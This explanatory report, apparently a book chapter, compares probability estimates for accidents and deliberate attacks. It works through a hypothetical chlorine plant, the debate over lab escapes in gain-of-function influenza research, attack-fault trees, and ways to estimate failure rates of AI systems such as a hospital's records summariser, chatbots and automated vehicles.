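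This method requires an estimate of the damage for every combination of defence and attack, the effect of each emergency measure, and the budgets on both sides. It doesn't require an estimate of the attacker's beliefs, because the defender plans for the worst the attacker could do. The National Academies point out that an attacker with some other goal would do no more damage than the model predicts. That partly answers DHS's complaint about all-knowing terrorists, since a defence that holds against them should also hold against less capable ones. But such a defence may waste money. Splitting the protection loses 60,000 lives, on average, if the attacker attacks B whatever the defender does.

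Defenders can also gain by being unpredictable. In a typical security game, the defender chooses how often to guard each target, and the attacker learns these frequencies but not where the guards will be on a given night. Suppose one patrol can fully protect either the chlorine valve or the lorries. If it always guards the valve, the intruder takes a lorry, with 6 expected deaths. If it guards the valve on 62.5% of nights, chosen at random, and the lorries on the rest, the intruder can expect 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 deaths from the valve and 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 from a lorry. Any other split would give him a target with more expected deaths. An intruder who learned the schedule, perhaps from a friend among the guards, could defeat this plan.

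### Choosing without a single attack probability

What should a defender do without knowing what the attacker can find out? Brown and Cox recommend robust choice. The analyst lists the attack probabilities that are consistent with the evidence, calculates the expected loss for each, and picks the defence whose worst result is the least bad. For their original attacker, who wants only to succeed, there are three cases:

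| What the attacker can learn | Probability of attack A, B | Deaths if defender protects A | Deaths if defender protects B | Deaths if defender splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes his choice | 0, 1 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4, 0.6 | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 0.3, 0.42 | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the bottom row, the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work and doesn't attack if neither would. The worst results are 612,000 deaths for protecting A, 342,000 for protecting B and 144,000 for splitting, so splitting is the robust choice.

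The bottom row is the only case in which there may be no attack, so Brown and Cox describe it as the one with the lowest risk to the defender. The probability of an attack there is 72%. But with split protection, expected deaths are 144,000, compared with 120,000 when the attacker learns nothing, because an attacker who knows what will work wastes no attempts.

Robust choice needs less data than the other methods, but someone still has to decide which cases to include, and the method ignores how plausible each case is. If the defender rules out the bottom row and the probability that the attacker can learn nothing useful is above 37.5%, protecting B leads to fewer expected deaths than splitting. A defender with good evidence about that probability would do better to use it. With equal weight on all three rows, splitting is also best on average, with 136,000 deaths against 194,000 for protecting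 B.

### Deterrence and displacement

Defenders may also be able to deter attacks, unlike equipment failures. Brown and Cox suggest revealing credible information about countermeasures so that attackers no longer expect to find weaknesses the defender has missed. The National Academies add that even terrorists who are prepared to die fear capture more than death. If so, a visible risk of arrest may deter them more than a stronger lock would.

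But attackers who abandon one target may choose another. The National Academies mention terrorists who might switch from hijacking aircraft to bombing them, or from well-guarded cities to less protected regions. They also describe the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, in which terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb in Malta, where security was minimal. The bag went through Frankfurt and London without inspection because staff at each airport assumed it had been inspected in Malta. Better inspection of passengers starting their journey in London would not have stopped it. Similarly, if a guard post at the chlorine plant leads an intruder to attack the next town instead, it protects the plant but does not make the country safer.

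### How far anyone has tested these methods

Brown and Cox complain that nobody has shown that the formula performs better than chance. They also cite Tetlock's research as evidence that expert judgements of political events are "slightly less useful than purely random guesses". That judgement of experts is too harsh as a general verdict, because superforecasters later succeeded on short-range questions.

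Ezell pointed to a US military project that aimed to forecast international crises with 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation that found very simple models came close to this target by predicting that each country would go on as before. Such models are usually right, but they miss the start and end of every conflict. An analyst who predicted "no attack" at the chlorine plant every year could likewise have an excellent record.

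There is also little evidence for the alternatives. A National Academies committee compared the decision tree, the optimisation model and the game with random payoffs by checking them against its own recommendations, not against real attacks. It did not yet know how long the game would take to compute for a realistically sized problem. According to the National Research Council, students at the US Naval Postgraduate School have used attacker-defender models in more than 100 studies of power grids, railways and other networks. These studies are good evidence that analysts can build such models from public data, but they don't show that attackers behave as the models assume.

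DHS's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes have passed a stricter test, a comparison of their predictions with what happened. Even so, the National Research Council reports that uncertainty by a factor of three to ten is not uncommon in mature risk assessments. For attacks, the nearest substitute for that comparison is a red team, a group of people who play the terrorists and try to win. The manager of the chlorine plant could hire a red team, which can find an attack that the analysts overlooked. But its members are not the people who might really attack, and they cannot show how often anyone will try.

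## Accident and attack estimates compared on one system

Suppose the chlorine plant has three interlocks, automatic devices that keep the outlet valve shut whenever the pipe beyond it is open to the air. Each interlock fails once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the valve receives a command to open at the wrong time. If the three fail independently, the probability that all of them fail on the same demand is

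0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. With ten such demands a year, mistaken commands would release gas about once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose an attacker gets into the control system and sends the command 10,000 times. If every try is independent and has the same one-in-a-million chance, he succeeds with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. In one campaign he has put the interlocks through a thousand years' worth of demands. Even 1% may be too high, because somebody could notice what he is doing. If each try carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting caught, his chance of success falls to about 0.1%.

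A more capable attacker looks for a weakness that all three interlocks share, such as a single maintenance password that switches them all off. If such a weakness exists with probability 0.1 and the attacker finds it half the time, he succeeds in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of campaigns. This figure can't be compared directly with the one-in-a-million accident figure, which is per demand. The plant's security experts estimated that somebody starts a campaign once in 1,000 years. At that rate, attacks release gas about 5 times in 100,000 years, which is five times as often as accidents.

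An engineer who used the beta-factor model would also have rejected the one-in-a-million estimate. If 5% of each interlock's failures have a cause that disables all three, the probability of a triple failure is about 1 in 2,000. But that 5% covers only accidental causes. The maintenance password might never disable the interlocks by accident, so it would add nothing to the engineer's figure, even though its existence is enough for the attacker to disable them.

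### What each precaution changes

| Change | Accident, per demand | Attacker who tries 10,000 times | Attacker who looks for a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 5% |
| Fourth identical interlock | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 5% |
| Routine tests twice as often | 1 in 8 million | 0.12% | 5% |
| Red team finds no weakness | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 2.6% |
| Wiring diagrams kept secret | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1% |
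| Secret diagrams leak | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 10% |

A fourth identical interlock would not stop an attacker who has the password, because he can switch it off along with the other three. A fourth interlock from another manufacturer might not share that weakness, but it would still fail once in 100 demands. The attacker would disable the first three and get past the fourth in 0.05% of campaigns if he gets one try at it, and in 3.2% if he gets 100. The manager should therefore also limit the number of tries, for example by making the control system lock after three bad commands.

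The row for routine tests assumes that every failure comes from a hidden defect that lasts until the next test. Testing twice as often then halves each interlock's failure probability and divides the probability of a triple failure by eight. But a technician who sends ordinary commands will never discover what the password does, while a red team might. If a red team that would find an existing weakness half the time finds nothing, the probability that there is one falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the attacker's chance of success falls to 2.6%. The last figure assumes that the attacker is no better than the red team at finding a weakness, though he may have months to search and the red team had only a week.

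Keeping the wiring diagrams secret does not prevent accidents, and may cause some if technicians have to work without them. In the table, secrecy cuts an attacker's assumed chance of finding the weakness from 50% to 10%. If an employee sells him the diagrams, he will certainly find any weakness, and the manager may never learn of the sale.

Repairs can temporarily increase the risk of both accidents and attacks. With one interlock out of service, the other two fail together on 1 in 10,000 demands. If each interlock is out for 1% of the time, the accident probability averages about 4 in a million per demand. An attacker who knows the repair schedule can time his attempts for a repair, when 1,000 tries would give him a 9.5% chance of success. The accident rate returns to normal once the repair is finished. Removing the password would permanently end that attack, but the attacker could then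 look for another.

### Ten quiet years

By the rule of three, ten years without an accidental release put a 95% upper bound of 0.3 per year on the accident rate. This is a weak limit, but the interlocks had to work about 100 times in those years, so the record contains some evidence about them. The manager doesn't know how many times, if any, an attacker tested them.

At least three explanations are consistent with ten years without a successful attack. In the first, somebody attacks every year with a 5% chance of success, and the plant has been lucky. The probability of ten years without a successful attack is then 60%. In the second, attacks have the same chance of success but occur only once in 1,000 years on average, so the probability is almost 100%. The record is therefore less than twice as likely under the second explanation as under the first, although the annual risk is 1,000 times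 lower. In the third, several people would like to attack but the guards deter them. This also fits the record almost perfectly, but a manager who removes the guards because of the record may soon face an attack.

A record of failed attempts would be more useful. If the plant had detected ten serious campaigns and all had failed, the manager could put a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next one succeeds, assuming the next attacker is no more capable than the previous ones. A log with no attempts is evidence of a low threat only if the plant would have noticed an attempt.

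In a dispute about laboratory safety, the virologist Ron Fouchier points out in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that there have been no recorded intentional or accidental releases in more than a century of influenza research. He treats the two records alike. A century of research provides many opportunities for accidents, although records from the early decades are probably incomplete. Opportunities for deliberate release depend on how many people wanted to release a virus and could have obtained one, and nobody has counted them.

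### Estimates of a pandemic from a laboratory accident

Fouchier and others had modified bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, partly to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated the risk as

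P(pandemic) = P(a worker is infected) × P(the infection spreads worldwide)

For the first factor, they used American reports of 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the second, they used a range of 5% to 60% from simple models of how flu spreads. The product is roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Using records from one American research institute for the first factor, with 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, they got a product of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

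The first infection rate is probably too low for an average level 3 laboratory, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels. It may be too high for flu experiments, which usually take place in laboratories with extra precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledge both problems and call the calculation illustrative.

They also estimate that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of 7 billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected. These inputs imply between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths, but the published range is 2 million to 1.4 billion. The 2 million looks like a mistake, since their expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year is consistent with a lower figure of 20 million.

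The risk grows with the number of laboratories. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, start from the same 0.2% and calculate the chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories in ten years:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^(10 × 10) = 18%

If an infected worker has a 1–30% chance of starting a pandemic, this implies a probability of about 0.2–5% for the decade. Their headline figure of 27% comes from a worst case with an escape rate of 2.4% per year. They derived that rate from an early risk assessment for a planned laboratory in Kansas, which dealt with foot-and-mouth virus. That virus infects livestock, so its escape rate is a doubtful guide to how often laboratory workers catch flu.

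Fouchier arrived at a far lower figure for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. None of the reported American infections involved a virus, so he started with a rate below 1 in 70,000 per person-year and multiplied it by a factor for each safeguard:

| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | – | 1 in 70,000 per person-year |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 0.1 | 1 in 700,000 |
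| Vaccination | 0.35 | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 0.2 | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten workers | 10 | 1 in 1 million per laboratory-year |

He then reduced the chance of spread from 5–60% to between 0.00025% and 0.003%. He divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets. His estimate is therefore less than one escape with onward transmission in 33 billion years. Each end of his range is about 40 million times lower than the corresponding result from Lipsitch and Inglesby's inputs, although both calculations start from the same American reports.

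Lipsitch and Inglesby object in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* that the upper bound after no infections is 3 divided by the exposure, not 1 divided by the exposure, though this changes the result only threefold. They also call the factor of 10 for better equipment and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary, and argue that drugs and vaccines would reduce the virus that workers shed by a factor of perhaps 5 to 8 at best. Many of the workers in the data behind the original 0.2% rate already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing that rate again counts the same protection twice.

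Their most damaging objection is that Fouchier's safeguards can fail together, like the three interlocks. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff removed dangerous material from containment because they thought it was harmless. The original lab's sealed cabinets and trained staff do not protect people in the building that receives such material. A worker whose infection goes unnoticed receives no drugs and is not quarantined. Klotz and Sylvester quote a simulation by Merler and colleagues, in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, in which 5–15% of escapes went undetected. Even at 5%, the chance of spread would be hundreds of times Fouchier's figure.

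Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, accepts Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument and applies it to 30 laboratories over ten years. The chance of an escape is then 0.03%, compared with 45% at the rate of 0.2%. Fouchier (2015) replied that Dutch and American inspectors had audited his facility, and that many of the arguments against his work apply equally to research on natural viruses. An audit is evidence that the safeguards exist, but much weaker evidence that their failure probabilities multiply to one in 33 billion.

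None of the participants was neutral, since Fouchier's career depended on the research and Klotz and Sylvester wanted a ban. Still, an estimate based on past infections seems more credible than one that assumes the failures of six or seven safeguards are independent.

More recent work supports neither extreme. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a later estimate by Klotz, for 14 laboratories, of a 15.8% chance of a release in five years and about a 2.5% chance of a pandemic. In the paper's simulations of a virus like the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, one infected worker led to an outbreak of at least 50 people 42% of the time. Testing all staff weekly reduced this to 20–30%. Such tests would do little to stop a worker who steals a sample without becoming infected.

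### Estimates of a deliberate release

Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for a calculation of the risk from theft and misuse but did not attempt one. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reports the common explanation that malevolent people are unpredictable, while laboratory accidents at least leave a record. Inglesby and Relman (2016), in *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately*, complained that misuse had received little attention in the debate.

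*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives three estimates of the risk of human extinction, rather than of a pandemic, and describes them as rough first guesses.

The first estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant put the probability that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 at 2%. Nobody had tested the participants' calibration. The question also covers both accidents and attacks, since an engineered pandemic could begin with an accidental leak or an intentional release, as *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* points out.

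The second starts from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual probability of a pandemic from an American laboratory accident at 0.002–0.1%. Gryphon had judged misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie double the figure. They multiply it by four because they assume that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, and then by a 1 in 10,000 chance that a pandemic leads to extinction, a number they call somewhat arbitrary:

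(0.002% to 0.1%) × 2 × 4 × 0.0001 = 1.6 to 80 in 100 million per year

The third estimate extrapolates from past attacks. In earlier studies, the probability that a chemical or biological attack killed at least x people fell in proportion to x^(−0.5). Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack with 5 billion deaths leads to extinction:

1 × (5 billion)^(−0.5) × 0.1 = 1.4 in a million per year

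A similar calculation for wars gives 0.5 in a million. It uses an exponent of −0.41, one new war every two years, and a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths.

The formula for attacks assumes that every attack kills at least one person. But the rate of one a year includes hoaxes and threats, and only one of the 42 recorded bioterrorism incidents killed anybody. Counting only deadly attacks would divide the result by about 40. On the other hand, past attackers did not have the biotechnology that future attackers may have, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider that technology the main source of future risk.

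The accident estimate of 0.01% is for a pandemic from one laboratory, while the attack estimate of 1.4 in a million is for extinction caused by anyone in the world. The first figure is 70 times larger, but this doesn't mean that accidents are 70 times more dangerous. Comparing the two requires converting both to the same event, such as a pandemic that starts anywhere in a given year. The conversion below assumes 14 laboratories, drops the extinction factors, and uses the power law for attacks with at least 17 million deaths.

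| Cause and method | Calculation | Pandemics per year worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, from recorded infections | 14 × (0.01% to 0.1%) | 0.14–1.4% |
| Accident, from Rotterdam's safeguards | 14 × 1 in 33 billion | Less than 1 in 2 billion |
| Accident, from Gryphon's assessment | 4 × (0.002% to 0.1%) | 0.008–0.4% |
| Deliberate release, from Gryphon's assessment | Same as accidents | 0.008–0.4% |
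| Deliberate release, from the power law | 1 × (17 million)^(−0.5) | 0.02% |

Even after conversion, the third and fourth rows cannot show which cause is more likely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie copied the accident figure to get the one for misuse, so the two would be equal whatever the true probabilities were. The power law is a separate source, but it extrapolates from attacks that mostly killed nobody to one that kills millions. It also covers every biological or chemical attack, not only those that use viruses from these laboratories, so closing the 14 laboratories would reduce the accident estimates to zero but leave the power-law estimate unchanged.

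Recorded infections are some evidence that the risk of a laboratory accident is not negligible, but they do not show whether it is larger than the risk of a deliberate release.

### Attack-fault trees

An attack-fault tree puts both risks in one model. It combines a fault tree with an attack tree, a similar diagram whose lowest events are an attacker's steps instead of component failures. For the chlorine plant, the top event could be a gas release, with an OR gate below it. One branch would contain the three interlocks failing by chance, and the other an attacker finding and using the password.

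*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) points out that OR gates work differently in fault trees and attack trees. Suppose there are two ways to cause a release, with probabilities of 3% and 5%. If both are independent accidents, the probability of a release is 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 7.9%. If they are methods of attack and the attacker has time for only one, he picks the one more likely to succeed, and the probability is 5%.

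An AND gate that joins an attack to an accident is hard to evaluate because the attacker may be able to wait for the accident. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of switching off two interlocks but cannot affect the third, which is broken 1% of the time. If he acts at a random moment, his chance of success is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%. If a control-room display shows him when the third interlock is broken, he can wait for that moment, and his chance is 50%. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) therefore requires the analyst to consider how much the attacker can observe about any failures before he acts.

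The same work finds that there is usually no single best attack. One attack might cost $1,000 and succeed 1% of the time, while another costs $50,000 and succeeds 5% of the time. The analyst can calculate which attacks have no alternative that is both cheaper and more likely to succeed. Choosing among them requires knowing the attacker's budget and how much he wants to succeed, which the tree does not include.

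Some security specialists doubt that the attack branches should have probabilities. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes how Brooke and Paige adapted fault trees to computer security in 2003, while warning that it is "difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events". They still valued the finished tree as an "attack handbook" that sets out how a system can fail, though it would be equally useful to an attacker who obtained it.

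If the analyst does have a figure for each branch, adding them is easy. Pieters and colleagues express attacks as an expected number per year partly so that they can stand next to accident rates. For the chlorine plant, the total is

10 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00006 releases per year

An insurer could use this total of 0.00006 per year to set a premium while the plant stays as it is. But the single figure doesn't show that almost all of its uncertainty comes from one term, the rate of campaigns. If that rate is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the total could be anywhere from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200 per year.

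The total also becomes unreliable when the manager changes the defences, because attackers may respond. McGill's *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis for Homeland Security* (2008) uses one method for accidents and attacks, and allows for attackers who move towards more attractive targets. An analyst using an attack-fault tree can also allow for attackers' responses by recalculating the attack branch for each design.

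| | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual unit | Failures per demand or per year | Campaigns per year, and successes per campaign |
| Main evidence | Component records, tests and past incidents | Judgements of intent and ability, and staged attacks |
| Relevant conditions | The average over time | The moment the attacker chooses |
| Extra identical safeguard | Helps until shared causes dominate | Does not help if one weakness defeats them all |
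| Secrecy | No benefit | Helps until somebody leaks the secret |
| Repair | Restores or lowers the failure rate | Closes one route, and the attacker may find another |
| Ten years without a release | Limits the rate to about 0.3 per year | Means little without a count of attempts |
| Several possible routes | Their probabilities add up | The attacker takes the best one |
| Change of design | Demands continue at the same rate | Attempts may stop, increase or move elsewhere |

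## Estimating accidental failure rates of AI systems

Suppose the hospital near the chlorine plant wants to use a language model to summarise each patient's medical records for the doctor on duty. Nobody intends any harm, so the hospital's safety engineer could try the methods for accidents. To use them, the engineer has to identify a component, a failure mode and an exposure, and it is not obvious what those are for a trained model.

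An engineer can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the reliability of its generators, transformers and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern neural networks do not divide into smaller mechanisms like these. The hospital's engineer can still treat the whole model as one component, or analyze it by function, such as "list the patient's allergies". Because a model does not wear out, the natural measure of exposure is the number of summaries it writes.

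Ten pumps of the same type usually fail at different times, but copies of a model all have the same flaws, so running more copies gives no protection against them. When the developer updates the model, the flaws may change suddenly, and the old failure record may no longer apply.

### An FMEA of a medical summariser

Suppose the hospital expects to produce 100,000 summaries a year. Before relying on them, it has doctors compare 5,000 randomly chosen summaries with the full records. An invented worksheet might look like this:

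| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect if nobody notices | Failures per 10,000 summaries | Share doctors catch | Chance that an uncaught failure does harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the file | Includes another patient's notes | Two patients with the same name | Treatment for the wrong illness | Fewer than 6 | 80% | ? | I |
| Summarise it | Leaves out an allergy | Unknown | Severe allergic reaction | 20 | 30% | ? | I |
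| Summarise it | Gives the wrong dose | Unknown | Overdose | 6 | 60% | ? | I |
| Summarise it | Adds an illness the patient never had | Unknown | Unnecessary test | 30 | 50% | ? | III |
| *Can the hospital put a number on it?* | No | Rarely | No | Yes, from the sample | Yes, by planting errors | Only by judgement | No, it is a category |

The doctors found ten missing allergies in 5,000 summaries, a rate of 20 per 10,000, with a 95% range of about 10 to 37. They found no summaries containing another patient's notes, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 per 10,000 for that error. To measure how many errors doctors catch, the hospital can plant some in practice summaries, although doctors who know about the exercise may read more carefully than usual.

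Records of AI failures rarely list a cause. When a model omits an allergy, nobody can identify the part of the model responsible, the way an engineer can open a failed pump and find a worn bearing. Not knowing the cause matters less for estimating the failure rate than for reducing it.

The weakest number is the chance that an uncaught error does harm. A missing allergy is dangerous only if the doctor then prescribes that drug. If this happens in 1 in 500 cases, the expected number of allergic reactions is

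100,000 × 0.002 × 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.28 per year

With 1 in 100 it would be 1.4 per year, and with 1 in 5,000 it would be 0.028. Checking another 5,000 summaries would not narrow this range much.

The engineer might propose a second model to check the first. If it catches 90% of missing allergies, whatever their cause, the rate falls from 20 to 2 per 10,000. But suppose half the omissions come from scanned pages too faint for either model to read. Both models then fail for the same reason, like two pumps that lose a shared power supply. The second model catches none of these omissions and 90% of the others, so the rate falls only to 11.

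### Published attempts

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to each step of a medical AI system's workflow and ranks the failure modes by risk priority number, using scores from experts. It traces wrong predictions to three causes: a hardware failure, an unstable model or an improper input. It rates hardware failures as rare and very unlikely to go unnoticed, so the main concerns are the model and its inputs.

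Its scoring scales fit the hospital's summariser badly. The worst detection score applies when more than 20% of failures go undetected. Doctors miss 70% of the omitted allergies and 20% of the wrong files, so the scale hardly separates two failure modes whose miss rates differ by a factor of 3.5. The frequency scale describes a failure as "unlikely" if it occurs less than 0.01% of the time, which could still mean ten failures a year at the hospital.

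Other researchers have used FMEA to look for social harms. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports that earlier work had proposed using it in companies' internal audits and to identify unfair treatment of particular groups and "social failure modes", but that nobody appeared to have studied practitioners' views of these uses. The same paper describes FMEA as complementary to system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for dangerous interactions between parts, even when each part is working. For example, the summariser could work as intended and still cause harm if doctors with a good summary stopped opening the full file.

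Engineers can start their list of failure modes from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), which catalogues many of them. It was written partly because software developers and lawyers tended to mistake these failures for ordinary software attacks. The hospital can use the catalogue to fill the worksheet's second column, but it still has to measure its own failure rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that reliability engineering and hazard analysis are still used comparatively little for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

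### Per query and per year

Suppose a public chatbot makes a dangerous error once in a million queries and answers 100 million queries a year. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−100)

which is as good as certain. The same failure rate can therefore sound negligible or alarming:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will this query produce a dangerous error? | 1 in 1,000,000 |
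| Will a user who asks 100 questions a year get one this year? | 1 in 10,000 |
| Will anybody get one this year? | Almost certainly |
| How many will there be this year? | About 100 |

This ambiguity has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk, which it defines as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that it matters whether the "event" is harm from one interaction or from at least one interaction during the year. The paper compares this to a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rains on four in ten such days or that it will rain for 40% of today.

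Companies have a reason to prefer the lower number. The Act normally classifies the sensitive uses it lists as high-risk, but a provider can avoid that classification by judging that its system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses whichever method gives the answer it wants. A provider that estimates probability by dividing observed harms by interactions can get zero by collecting too little data to observe any harm.

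An upper bound would reverse that incentive. A provider that tests 300 conversations and finds no harm would estimate a rate of zero, but its upper bound would be 1% by the rule of three, or a million harmful conversations in 100 million. Testing 30,000 conversations without finding harm would lower the bound to 10,000 in 100 million. Gasiola and colleagues mention upper bounds as a cautious option, but they think no single interpretation suits every case and recommend asking for estimates under several.

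The most useful number depends on the harm. For wrong doses, a hospital needs the expected number per year, because at least one is nearly certain whether it expects 10 or 100. If a single error could be catastrophic, the most useful number is the probability of at least one. Calculating either requires the number of queries as well as the error rate per query.

### Sampling from the operating environment

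The failure rate of a trained model also depends on what people give it. He and colleagues express the failure rate as an average over scenarios:

failure rate = Σ P(x) × f(x)

where P(x) is how often scenario x occurs, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it does not. A tester who chooses scenarios in the wrong proportions gets the wrong average, however many tests he or she runs.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates how measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases. Its example is a system that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, recognising 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, and either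 could have got 90.7% by weighting their results for cats and dogs by Germany's proportions.

Suppose 80% of the hospital's files are typed and 20% contain scanned pages. The model omits an allergy from 0.05% of summaries of typed files and 0.8% of summaries of scanned ones, which gives the overall rate of 0.2% in the worksheet. A developer who tested only typed files would have reported 0.05%. If the hospital takes over a clinic and the share of scanned files rises to 60%, the overall rate becomes 0.5%, even though the model is the same.

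To sample correctly, the tester has to describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Wiesbrock's main example is automatic trains that have to detect obstacles on the track. The tester needs to know which weather, signals and crossings the trains will encounter, and how often these occur together. A full table of combinations would quickly become too large to manage, so Wiesbrock has the tester specify how common each condition is and describe the main dependencies, such as summer being warmer than winter. An algorithm then works out how common the combinations are and draws test cases in those proportions.

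A representative sample contains few rare situations. If 1 in 10,000 files belongs to a patient with an unusual metabolic disease, a sample of 5,000 will probably contain none. The engineer can test extra files of this kind and give each one less weight when estimating the failure rate, as with the simulated power failures at the chlorine plant. This works only if the 1 in 10,000 figure is accurate.

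Some conditions also change in response to the system. He and colleagues distinguish variables such as the weather, which a self-driving car does not affect, from the behaviour of people who react to the car or try to make it fail. They suggest assuming reasonable worst cases for such behaviour. Similarly, doctors might write shorter notes once they know a model will summarise them, and the files in the hospital's original sample would then no longer be typical.

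### Counting miles

For automated vehicles, exposure is usually measured in distance. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average. By the rule of three, an automated fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take about seven months to cover that distance.

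A realistic fleet will eventually kill someone, however, and small improvements over human drivers are much harder to demonstrate. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, the fleet would have to drive roughly 7 billion miles, with 56 deaths, before the 95% upper bound on their death rate fell to the human rate. That would take 14 years, and by then the developers would have replaced the software many times.

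One way round this is to count less serious crashes. If there are 100 crashes with injuries for every death, the same comparison takes 70 million miles, or about seven weeks. The result applies to deaths only if automated and human drivers have the same ratio of injury crashes to deaths. A car that avoids most low-speed collisions but occasionally fails to detect a lorry at high speed would look safer than it is.

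Crash counts are hard to interpret without the distance driven. He and colleagues mention hundreds of reported crashes in road tests of automated vehicles, but 300 crashes in a million miles would be a far worse record than 300 in a billion. Road and weather conditions matter too, so a fleet that drives only in sunny cities should not be compared with a national average that includes icy country lanes. The human average also includes drunk drivers, so some people would consider it too low a standard.

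Targets for different machines use different units. He et al. cite a crash rate of 5 in 10 million per head of population for automated vehicles, which half the people in one survey would accept, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects. The robots' failure rate may be tolerable because a dropped parcel rarely kills anyone. To compare the vehicle target with a crash record measured in miles, an analyst would need to know how far people travel.

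### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Chatbot developers similarly have too little data, because they can test only a few thousand queries, while users may send millions or billions. If 1,000 test queries produce no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 300 in 100,000 by the rule of three. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gets more information from each query by measuring how close it came to producing a failure.

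Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. For a set of n queries, each asked once, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, this comes to 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

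Much of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a larger set of queries will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only 1 in n queries exceeds. They convert each probability p in the test to the score −ln(−ln p), fit a line to the ten highest scores, and extend the line to larger n.

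Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, Q(100) is 1 in a million and Q(1,000) is 1 in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and under the power law it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten:

| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The developer may have seen no dangerous answer at all in the test, and yet has good reason to expect one after release.

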